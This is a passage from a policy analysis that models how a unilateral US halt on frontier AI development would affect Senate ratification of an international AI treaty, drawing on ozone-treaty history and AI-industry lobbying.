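| Safety bloc | 30 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Industry-aligned | 35 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hawks | 25 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Opponents of treaties in general | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Without a halt, senators compare the treaty with no restraint. Only the safety bloc prefers the treaty, so it gets 30 votes.

Now suppose the United States has halted, and that if the treaty fails, Congress will repeal the halt with probability *p*. The value of rejecting the treaty is then

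*p* × (value of no restraint) + (1 − *p*) × (value of home halt only).

Rejecting the treaty is worth 10*p* to the industry-aligned senators, because a halt at home is worth nothing to them. The treaty is worth 5 to them, so they vote for it if *p* is below 0.5. For the hawks, rejection is worth 8*p* and the treaty 3, so they vote for it if *p* is below 0.375. The safety bloc always votes yes, and the opponents of treaties always vote no because even a permanent halt at home is worth 4 to them and the treaty only 2.

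The treaty therefore gets 90 votes if *p* is below 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.5, it loses the hawks and gets 65 votes, two short of the 67 it needs under Article II. If the president seeks approval by law instead, 65 votes are enough to end a filibuster and win a simple majority. Above 0.5, the treaty gets 30 votes, the same as without a halt.

The effect of a halt on the vote depends on what senators expect to happen after a rejection, which they may judge badly. Putnam observed that negotiators try to change each other's perceptions of how bad failure would be, and politicians at home would do the same. Supporters of the treaty would insist that the halt was permanent, while opponents would promise to repeal it within weeks. If the hawks believed the promise of repeal, they would vote no even if the halt would have lasted.

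### Which treaties would pass

A single treaty cannot show the size of a win-set, so suppose the treaty has three versions that differ in how well inspectors can verify Chinese compliance. Strong verification raises the treaty's value to the hawks from 3 to 5, and weak verification lowers it to 1. For simplicity, the other groups' values stay the same, though companies might object to intrusive inspections. The table shows the votes for each version.

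| Treaty | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong verification | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| Ordinary verification | 90 | 65 | 30 |
| Weak verification | 90 | 65 | 30 |

All three treaties pass under Article II when *p* is 0.1, only the strongly verified one passes when *p* is 0.4, and none passes when *p* is 0.6. Without a halt, none of them would get more than 30 votes. In this Senate, a halt therefore enlarges the win-set only if it is likely to last.

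The largest win-set may not produce the best treaty. If Chinese negotiators knew that the Senate would ratify even the weakly verified version, they would have less reason to accept strict inspections. At *p* = 0.4, the American president could truthfully tell them that only strong verification would pass. That would help if China were willing to accept strong verification, but otherwise there would be no treaty.

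### When senators prefer the halt to the treaty

The hawks in the table place no value on a home halt. Actual hawks might value one, because a halt under US control involves no foreign inspectors and Congress can end it without consulting anyone. If they value such a halt at 4 and the ordinary treaty still at 3, they vote against the treaty even when repeal is impossible (*p* = 0), and it gets only 65 votes. Any chance of repeal makes rejection even more attractive to them.

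Senators have taken this position before. After the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, Thad Cochran, who had voted against it, said the United States should continue its own moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999).

Negotiators could respond by strengthening the treaty's verification. The strongly verified version is worth 5 to the hawks, so it would win them back as long as *p* was below 0.25. Negotiators could also make the treaty easier to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the 1991 START treaty on strategic weapons had a 15-year limit and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A similar clause would give hawks some of the flexibility they like in a halt, but it might not be enough. The Arms Control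 Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes how the test ban treaty failed even though the Clinton administration had offered a safeguard under which the president would be prepared to withdraw if the country could no longer be confident in a critical nuclear weapon. An easy exit also makes a treaty less valuable to people who want lasting limits.

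A reversible halt could also become less appealing over time. The freedom to restart is worth most while the United States is ahead, and in Gan's scenario that lead is gone after 12 months. If the value hawks place on the halt fell from 4 to 2 over that period, they would support the ordinary treaty again, but only if *p* was below about 0.17, which means they would have to be nearly certain that repeal was impossible when they had most reason to want it.

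Rejecting a treaty need not be final either. Putnam suggested that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition to the Versailles treaty in 1919, may have hoped for a second proposal that he liked better and that other countries would still accept. Senators who were comfortable with a halt at home could likewise reject a treaty and wait for a better one. Waiting would hurt the industry-aligned senators, because it would prolong the outcome they liked least, a halt at home without a treaty.

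### Seventy votes for repeal

A more serious problem with the example is that the industry-aligned senators, the hawks and the opponents of treaties, who together have 70 votes, would all rather repeal the halt at home than keep it, even if the hawks valued the halt at 4. Seventy votes are enough to end a filibuster and for the Senate's part in overriding a veto. If these senators could vote on repeal, *p* would be close to 1 and the treaty would be back at 30 votes.

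Changing the numbers would not entirely remove the problem. A halt can turn a senator's no into a yes only if the senator prefers no restraint to the treaty and the treaty to a halt. Every vote the halt gains for the treaty therefore comes from a senator who would rather repeal the halt than ratify the treaty.

This matters less when the treaty already has nearly enough support. Suppose 60 senators would vote for the treaty anyway and would also defend the halt. At most 40 would then vote for repeal, which is short of a majority. The halt would have to win over only seven of them for the treaty to pass, compared with 37 in the invented Senate. A halt is therefore more likely to help ratify a treaty that already has broad support than to make up for a lack of it.

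The 30 members of the safety bloc could not have passed the halt on their own. It would have had to come from a presidential order, or from a Congress that was more supportive at the time, perhaps because of a recent accident. If that support were temporary, the treaty would have to reach the Senate quickly.

Events could also change senators' minds permanently. Suppose an accident lowers the value of no restraint from 8 to 4 for the hawks and from 10 to 6 for the industry-aligned senators. The ordinary treaty would then get 90 votes at any *p* below 0.75, because resuming development would be less attractive to both groups. If those values fell to 2 and 4, both groups would vote for the treaty without any halt, and the accident alone would explain the ratification. In the invented Senate, a halt therefore helps ratification only while something blocks repeal or after events have changed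 what senators want.

Repeal is difficult in practice. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes research with Nate Birkhead on every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Of the five types of bill they compared, repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. One reason is that a repeal restores a known earlier policy, which leaves little room for the trades that build majorities. The party that passed the law also tends to defend it, and the law creates beneficiaries who resist losing it.

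The last of these obstacles might be weak for a halt. Social Security is hard to repeal because many people would lose money they rely on. A halt lowers the risk of catastrophe for everyone, but that benefit is hard to see, while a few companies and their investors bear large losses. Its opponents would therefore be better organised than the people it protects.

The timing is also unfavourable. Ragusa found that repeals are most likely in the first ten years after a law passes, and when a united majority has recently regained power after a long time out of it. A treaty that came two years after a halt would fall well within those ten years.

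Congress can also undo a law without repealing it. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act after the 2016 election, but they cut its penalty for going without health insurance to zero. Congress could similarly leave an AI halt in place but refuse to fund the agency that enforces it, or a president could decline to enforce it. Senators estimating *p* would have to include these possibilities, so *p* is higher than the record of formal repeals suggests.

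### Who controls the agenda

The order of votes could decide the result. If congressional leaders block any vote on repeal and senators expect them to keep doing so, the ordinary treaty gets 90 votes in the original example. If the leaders allow a repeal vote first, the same senators, with the same preferences, vote 70 to 30 to repeal the halt, and the treaty then gets only 30 votes. Holding the treaty vote first would not be enough by itself to get the treaty approved, because senators who expected a repeal vote afterwards would still vote against it.

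In Romer and Rosenthal's model, one official decides what goes before the voters, but in Washington several people share that power. Only the president can submit a treaty, and a president who wanted one could veto a repeal of the halt. If all 435 members of the House voted, 146 of them could sustain the veto even if 70 senators wanted to override it. The Speaker could also keep a repeal bill off the floor, although a majority of members can force a vote by petition. By keeping the halt in force, the House could help a treaty win votes in the Senate.

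Opponents can use the same powers. They might attach the repeal to a spending bill that the president could not easily veto, or delay the treaty until after an election. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, withheld consideration of the test ban treaty for almost two years. The Arms Control Association reported that the majority leader, Trent Lott, then called a quick vote because he was confident the treaty would fail. From January 2027 the Senate will have a Democratic majority leader, who could prevent such tactics for two years but cannot make promises for the next Senate.

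Some senators would anticipate these effects and oppose the halt itself. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) models two players who repeatedly choose between two policies as circumstances change. Whichever policy they adopt stays in place until both agree to replace it. Each player therefore sometimes rejects a policy that would be better now because adopting it would weaken their position later. For example, fiscal conservatives may oppose extra spending in a recession because they expect liberals to block cuts once the economy recovers.

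A hawk might likewise accept a six-month halt after an accident on its own merits, but oppose it for fear that the safety bloc would refuse to end it without a treaty. When the model is extended to larger groups, this resistance grows as the required majority rises, so it could be severe where a change takes 60 or 67 votes.

According to Dziuda and Loeper, an expiry date reduces the problem because the current policy no longer becomes the default for later decisions. More senators might accept a halt that ended automatically after a year, but those who expected it to lapse would feel little pressure to ratify a treaty. A more durable halt would increase that pressure, but it would also give opponents more reason to block the halt.

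### The no-agreement outcome in China

A halt in the United States also changes China's fallback, but in the opposite direction. Chinese leaders who reject a treaty would otherwise face continued competition with American laboratories, but under a halt they could keep developing AI while those laboratories are stopped. By Putnam's reasoning, they would then lose less from having no agreement, so they would accept fewer treaties.

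Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value competition without limits at 4, an American halt alone at 9 and the ordinary treaty at 6. Rejecting the treaty is then worth 9 − 5*p* to them, so they accept it only if *p* is above 0.6, meaning they think the Americans would probably start again without it. But the Senate in the example ratifies the treaty only if *p* is below 0.375, so no value of *p* satisfies both countries. If Chinese leaders valued an American halt alone at 7 instead of 9, they would accept the treaty at any *p* above one third, and both countries would agree to it if *p* were between one third and 0.375.

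The lower value may be more accurate. A rival that depends on American discoveries would slow down when the Americans stopped, as in Gan's scenario, and Chinese leaders may fear the technology for their own reasons. Still, the more convincingly an American president shows senators that the halt will last, the less China has to fear from refusing to sign. The two countries might also judge *p* differently, which could widen or close the range.

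### Whether supporters would stay active

The safety bloc votes for the treaty at every value of *p*, but a halt that is certain to last reduces its gain over the alternative from 10 to 4. The groups these senators represent might then campaign less hard for the treaty. Industry-aligned senators would lose 5 from the treaty without a halt, but would gain 5 from it with this one.

If 90 senators backed the treaty, some loss of enthusiasm among its supporters would matter little for ratification, but it could matter a great deal for whether the halt is repealed. Supporters of restraint who believe they have won may stop donating, lobbying and watching the committees where opponents could weaken the halt. That would raise *p*, and the treaty would lose the votes of senators who had supported it only because they expected the halt to last. Putnam noted that the effective win-set depends on which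 groups stay active, so opponents could gain influence if supporters relax after an early success.

The campaign against nuclear testing gives some reason to expect this. It faded after the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, although the United States kept testing underground until 1992. The treaty had removed the most visible danger, radioactive fallout, and an AI halt might reassure people similarly. But if the halt seemed unlikely to last, its supporters would have more reason to campaign for the treaty. In the example, the treaty's advantage to the safety bloc rises from 4 to 10 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so the treaty's supporters have the most to gain when it has the fewest votes.

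Well-informed supporters might also doubt that a halt at home makes them safer. In Gan's calibration, some domestic rules that slow the leader, such as a monthly cap on risk, reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the world's overall chance of one, because the rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Safety senators who accepted this would value a home halt at much less than 6. They would have more reason to keep pressing for the treaty and less reason to defend the halt if the treaty failed.

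## When regulated firms come to support a treaty

In the invented Senate, industry-aligned senators ranked a treaty above a halt only at home. That ranking is based on the assumption that companies under a domestic rule want their foreign competitors to face it too. A company that pays to obey a rule can lose sales to rivals that do not, and it can then fight the rule or try to extend it to those rivals. In the second case, it ends up on the same side as campaigners who wanted the rule for its own sake.

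Economists call this an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers. Bruce Yandle coined the phrase to describe support for laws against Sunday liquor sales. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Yandle noted in the Cato Institute's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that uniform federal pollution standards can similarly benefit existing firms by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

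The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre applied the idea to foreign policy. *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (1995) traced the history of 13 American laws that threaten to restrict imports from countries that ignore conservation measures. The laws came from both environmentalists and American companies that existing rules had put at a disadvantage. Her book *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000) covered endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries. According to Stevis's review of the same title, she found no case in which either environmentalists or industry could get the United States to push its rules abroad without engaging the other's interests. Other countries tended to give in when the United States credibly threatened to close a market that it dominated.

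DeSombre's book explains why Congress tries to extend American rules to other countries, which is a different question from whether 67 senators will approve a treaty. Stevis also objected that the book says little about what government agencies want for themselves, and wondered how far the American experience applies elsewhere.

### Policies that create their own supporters

Research on climate policy describes a related process called policy feedback, in which a policy affects the groups that later defend or attack it. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments build support for climate policy by giving companies benefits, and that penalties on polluters do not have the same effect. In a passage that Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* quotes, they explain that support for low-carbon industries brings new economic interests into the coalition. Those industries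 later back measures that impose costs on polluters, such as a carbon price. CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* summarizes the argument as "carrots buy sticks".

In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and colleagues argue that early policies can make later ones easier by lowering the cost of clean technology, creating companies that profit from it, and easing the fear that other countries will free-ride. Some polluters also change sides. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes carbon-intensive companies that can adapt and have joined green groups in demanding public spending on the transition.

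This research is less encouraging for a unilateral halt than it may seem, because a halt starts by penalizing companies and creates no new industry unless the law also leaves them something to sell or pays them to change. The two cases below suggest that such provisions matter more than whether a domestic rule comes first.

### The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It campaigned against regulation and lost (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other consumer brands followed,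 and in 1978 the federal government banned nonessential aerosol uses.

European governments rejected the American approach, so producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because the United States acted alone, although some of that loss must have come from consumers who had already turned against the sprays. American factories had spare capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

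Losing business to unregulated foreign competitors was not enough to make DuPont seek a treaty around 1980. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the limits on CFCs beyond aerosols and eventually to ban the chemicals, DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. The pressure soon eased anyway, because new scientific reports lowered the predicted damage and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. For several years, the main political effect of the aerosol ban was organised opposition to further limits, as the backlash hypothesis would predict.

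The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. By 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A DuPont environmental manager and the director of the Alliance concluded that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont followed. In its position statement that month, DuPont listed trade and "economic equity" among its reasons for wanting countries to act together. It also estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

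DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs. Ordinary CFCs earned little, but the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the money and expertise to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were still available, so the new market depended on governments restricting them. Refrigerator makers had limited reason to object, because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's price. DuPont's support also depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

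Even after the company changed its position, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who tried to weaken the American negotiating position in 1987. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the State Department warned of "unilateral U.S. controls" if the talks failed, because the courts would probably force the EPA to cut CFCs at home. Without a treaty, the administration therefore faced one-sided cuts that it could not easily prevent. A domestic AI halt with a low chance of repeal would put a government in much the same position. The president's economic advisers also estimated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20 percent cut would exceed the costs by about 100 to 1. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA in June, and in September governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

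The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* (1988). Twenty-seven of those senators could have voted no without defeating the treaty, so the vote shows little about how much the companies' support mattered.

The aerosol ban cannot by itself explain a change that came eight years later. It probably helped, because it had made CFCs less profitable and shown that the United States would act alone. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, gives domestic regulation a large role, but she includes the stricter rules that companies expected next. Companies preferred uniform international limits to such rules. In 1987, DuPont was still telling Congress that there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation" (quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile history of the company). Its support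 for the treaty was partly an attempt to avoid a unilateral rule. For AI, this suggests that a credible threat of a halt might win over some companies before any halt began, perhaps with less backlash.

### The AIM Act and the Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. These chemicals had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners because they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat.

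American manufacturers wanted this treaty before Congress passed any law to phase down HFCs. They lobbied the White House for it during the first two years of the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kennedy threatens to bring down major bipartisan energy bill*. Some Republicans asked Trump to send it to the Senate, but he never did, according to the same newspaper's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

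In 2019 the Democrat Tom Carper and the Republican John Kennedy, who later sponsored the AI Emergency Button Act, introduced a domestic bill to meet the treaty's targets. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act would cut HFCs by 85 percent over 15 years, on the treaty's timetable. Sixteen senators from each party cosponsored it, and the National Association of Manufacturers, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Chemistry Council endorsed it, as Carper recalled in the Congressional Record's *Amendment to Montreal Protocol ("Kigali Amendment")* (2022). The bill became law in December 2020. The companies already wanted the treaty when they helped to pass this law, so the law was not the reason they supported the treaty.

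American firms had good commercial reasons to support the Kigali Amendment. They led in the newer refrigerants, and a worldwide phasedown of HFCs would create customers for them. A 2018 industry study, cited in Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*, predicted 33,000 additional American manufacturing jobs by 2027. The treaty would also forbid its members to trade HFCs with countries outside it, according to an article posted by Senator Hyde-Smith's office. The America First Policy Institute, which opposed the treaty, denied in its *Kigali Amendment Fact Sheet* that the United States would be shut out of world trade.

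Joe Biden submitted the Kigali Amendment to the Senate in November 2021, and it passed the following September with five votes to spare. The day before the vote, a business coalition urged senators to vote yes, and the Chamber had already warned that it might include the vote in its annual scorecard of members of Congress (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* credits business support with making Republican votes easier to win. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate Ratifies Anti-Consumer Kigali Amendment* deplores the result and attributes it to years of lobbying by the cooling industry and its environmentalist allies. Since the treaty's admirers and critics agree that business support helped it pass, they are probably right.

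It is harder to tell what the AIM Act contributed. Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, said that she supported ratification because Congress had already enacted the law needed to carry it out (Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, 2022). John Barrasso, who had helped to pass the same law, concluded that it made the treaty unnecessary. He told the Senate that the United States could amend or repeal its own law but would find a treaty much harder to change (Congressional Record, 2022). Like Cochran on nuclear testing, he preferred restrictions that Congress could lift. Nobody knows how either senator would have voted without the law.

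Opponents also thought the law could be revised. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Leads Coalition Letter on Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* noted that some HFC prices had quadrupled since the act passed, and argued that Congress could relax the law if costs proved high. In the invented Senate, this argument would give senators a reason to raise their estimate of *p*, the chance that the domestic rule would not last.

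Equal treatment of foreign competitors mattered less to the manufacturers than DeSombre's theory suggests. The treaty gives China until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 percent, while the United States must cut them by 85 percent by 2036. Senators voted 96 to 0 to make the secretary of state propose ending China's status as a developing country under the protocol. According to Senator Barrasso's office, objections from China and its supporters kept that proposal off the agenda in 2023. American companies backed the treaty even though their main rival got nine more years, and they seem to have cared more about export markets than about identical limits.

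### Substitutes, small numbers and trade penalties

The companies may have supported these treaties only because they had substitutes ready. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives to CFCs began long before the Montreal Protocol and made political action easier. DeSombre argues that no substitutes were ready. DuPont had stopped looking for them at the start of the 1980s, and in 1986 the Alliance still expected no fully satisfactory ones in the foreseeable future.

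Both accounts contain some truth. Chemists had identified promising substitutes for CFCs by 1980, but companies were not yet making most of them in volume at a price customers would pay. DuPont had spent some $70 million on the problem in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), so it had reason to expect to do well in a race to replace CFCs. In the HFC case, alternatives were already in production. Neither case shows companies supporting a treaty that would leave them with nothing to sell.

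The small number of producers also helped. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major companies among the winners from the Montreal Protocol. The losers were smaller producers, many in developing countries, and a great many users who each lost a little. Falkner writes that most of the industries that used CFCs did not get involved until governments had signed the treaty. The large producers did not all agree, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

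Trade penalties are a more serious problem for the coalition hypothesis, because they could produce the same lobbying without any domestic rule. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A company in such a country risks losing export markets, so it may want its government to join even if nobody regulates it at home. This explanation fits the HFC case well. Negotiators could put similar penalties into an AI treaty, but the threat would be weak until the treaty had been joined by countries that have large markets or control important supplies such as advanced chips.

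What happened after the Montreal Protocol may also make companies warier of repeating DuPont's choice. In 1986 DuPont accepted a cap on production. By 1990 governments had agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and Congress had taxed the profits from the remaining supply and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics firms, which had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. An AI company might similarly worry that supporting a mild treaty would lead to a strict one.

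### What would have to be true of AI

Two successful treaties on related chemicals suggest six conditions under which regulated companies come to support a treaty. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and these two leave out industries that never supported a treaty.

- Companies expect the domestic rule to last, or to get stricter, even without a treaty. DuPont lost interest in alternatives when the threat of regulation faded and changed its position when the threat returned. AI companies would have to believe that Congress would keep the halt and that the next president would enforce it.
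- Foreign rivals gain from the rule. Chinese developers would have to win customers from American ones during the halt. This could take time if their progress depends on American discoveries, and American companies would lose less if the law kept Chinese models out of the United States.
- Companies can make good money from something that the treaty allows. The halt would have to leave existing models and narrow systems legal, such as software that designs drugs or reads medical scans. Companies would also need confidence that these would stay legal.
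- The treaty offers companies something that the domestic rule does not. It might open members' markets to one another's permitted AI products, or replace a strict American halt with a milder limit that applied to everyone.
- The companies that gain are few and well organised, while the losses are small or widely spread. A few leading developers would have to profit from the treaty, and chipmakers, data-centre builders and investors would have to lose little or receive compensation.
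- Campaigners can accept the same text. Environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within ten years and DuPont wanted twenty or thirty, but both could live with a 50 percent cut as a start. AI safety groups would have to accept a treaty that let companies go on selling a great deal of AI.

The condition about profitable products looks the hardest to meet. The ozone treaty made customers buy a new, more expensive product, whereas a halt would stop companies from making the product their investors are waiting for. Developers would save the cost of training new models and could keep selling the old ones. But competitors could catch up once the frontier stopped moving, and prices would then fall. DuPont was giving up an ageing business with thin margins, while frontier AI developers expect their growth to come mainly from better models. Narrow systems would have to become very lucrative to make up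 for that lost growth.

If Chinese companies gained from an American halt, American companies would want a treaty, but China would be less willing to sign one. European chemical firms were in a similar position after 1978, when they had gained from the American aerosol ban and were suspicious of DuPont's new support for limits. They eventually accepted limits, partly because they too could make and sell the substitutes. Likewise, the AI products that a treaty left legal would probably have to be profitable in both China and the United States.

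## What AI companies and investors lobby for

DuPont made both CFCs and their substitutes, so it could lose from a domestic rule and still profit from a treaty. In the AI industry, different companies train models, supply chips and data centers, and build products on other firms' models. A halt in the United States alone would hurt most of these companies, and only some of them would benefit if a treaty were added.

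### Winners and losers

The table assumes a treaty like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. The entries are inferences from how each group makes money, not positions the companies have stated. Open-weight developers publish their trained models for anyone to download and run.

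| Group | Effect of a halt at home alone | What a treaty would change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | They cannot sell better models while Chinese rivals catch up | It stops the rivals too |
| Chip makers | They lose training orders at home but can still sell abroad, where export rules allow | They lose foreign training orders as well, unless the treaty eases export rules |
| Cloud and data-centre builders | Demand for training falls, but existing models still need computers | The loss lasts longer and spreads to their sites abroad |
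| American open-weight developers | They lose users to newer Chinese models | It stops those newer models, but probably delays their own for longer |
| Start-ups that use models | They keep existing models and can adopt better Chinese ones | They lose the future Chinese improvements |
| Lenders and shareholders | Expected profits fall and defaults become more likely | It protects the laboratories' shareholders, but lenders to data centres lose hope of an early restart |

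Frontier laboratories have the clearest reason to prefer a treaty to a halt at home, but their suppliers may well prefer the halt. A bank that has financed a data centre could tolerate a year-long halt if the borrower kept up its payments, but a treaty lasting decades would make it much harder to fill a building designed for training.

In the invented Senate, all 35 industry-aligned senators preferred the treaty to a halt at home. If some of them instead followed the chip makers and data-centre builders, and valued the halt at 5 and the ordinary treaty at 3, they would vote against the treaty even if the halt could not be repealed. With a low chance of repeal, the treaty had 90 votes, so it could lose at most 23 of these senators and still pass with the required 67.

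Negotiators might win over chip makers by easing export controls, for example by allowing sales to Chinese data centres that inspectors monitor. But they could lose other supporters by doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that he wants talks with China on AI safety but wants to keep the export controls. A laboratory and a chip maker could therefore both support a treaty in principle but disagree about its text.

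### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 61 percent more than the roughly $4.7 million they spent in the same quarter of 2025. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

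Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. In the first half of 2026, Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, about as much as in previous years. Over the same months, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

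These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for, because American law requires companies to list the bills and subjects they lobby on but not which side they took. Anthropic's spending has grown fastest, and it publicly supports more regulation than most of its competitors. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

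The laboratories have been lobbying Washington about antitrust law, which does bear on a slowdown because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some ways for companies to coordinate their pace are legally difficult and will need government support. Laboratories with large partners and growing market shares also have ordinary reasons to care about antitrust, so this is only weak evidence that they are lobbying for permission to slow down.

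### The fight over state laws

Many AI companies have put more effort into federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state rules, than into anything international. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. Large technology companies and investors supported the ban, while Anthropic opposed it. Senate Republicans then rewrote it as a condition on federal money for the states, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

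Fewer senators objected to the ban than voted to remove it. Ted Cruz, who had championed it in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But the industry had plainly failed to keep even Republican senators on its side when governors, state legislators and child-safety groups opposed the ban.

Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still needed Congress to act. The bipartisan talks there in 2026 stalled before producing a bill.

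*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. A company that faces unpredictable orders from the White House and different laws in each state has a reason to want one stable federal rule. In 1986, DuPont similarly preferred a treaty to the rules it expected at home.

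The pre-emption fight is a poor guide to how much power the industry would have over a treaty. Companies lost that fight because they needed Congress to pass legislation. To block a treaty, they would need only 34 of 100 senators to vote no.

### Super PACs and the midterms

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, brought the dispute into the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

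Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money is not spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Both networks support candidates from both parties.

Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

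AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, which suggests that the swing toward Democrats mattered more than the candidates' views on AI. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the cycle.

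Some accounts combine these results with the cryptocurrency industry's, which makes them look more decisive. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called. But crypto groups provided about $170 million of the combined spending, so the count reflects their results more than those of AI groups.

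Meta set up separate groups for state elections and had committed about $65 million to them by early 2026. State legislators do not vote on treaties, so this money is mainly further evidence that Meta's first concern was state law.

Losses in November may not reassure a Republican senator considering a vote for a treaty, because the pivotal 11th Republican may well hold a safe seat and worry more about a primary than a general election. Crypto groups did much better in primaries. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. The AI networks could copy that strategy, although neither has yet campaigned for or against a treaty.

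### From the September call to the Paris Call

In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in each laboratory, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding the evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and later that month technology executives urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

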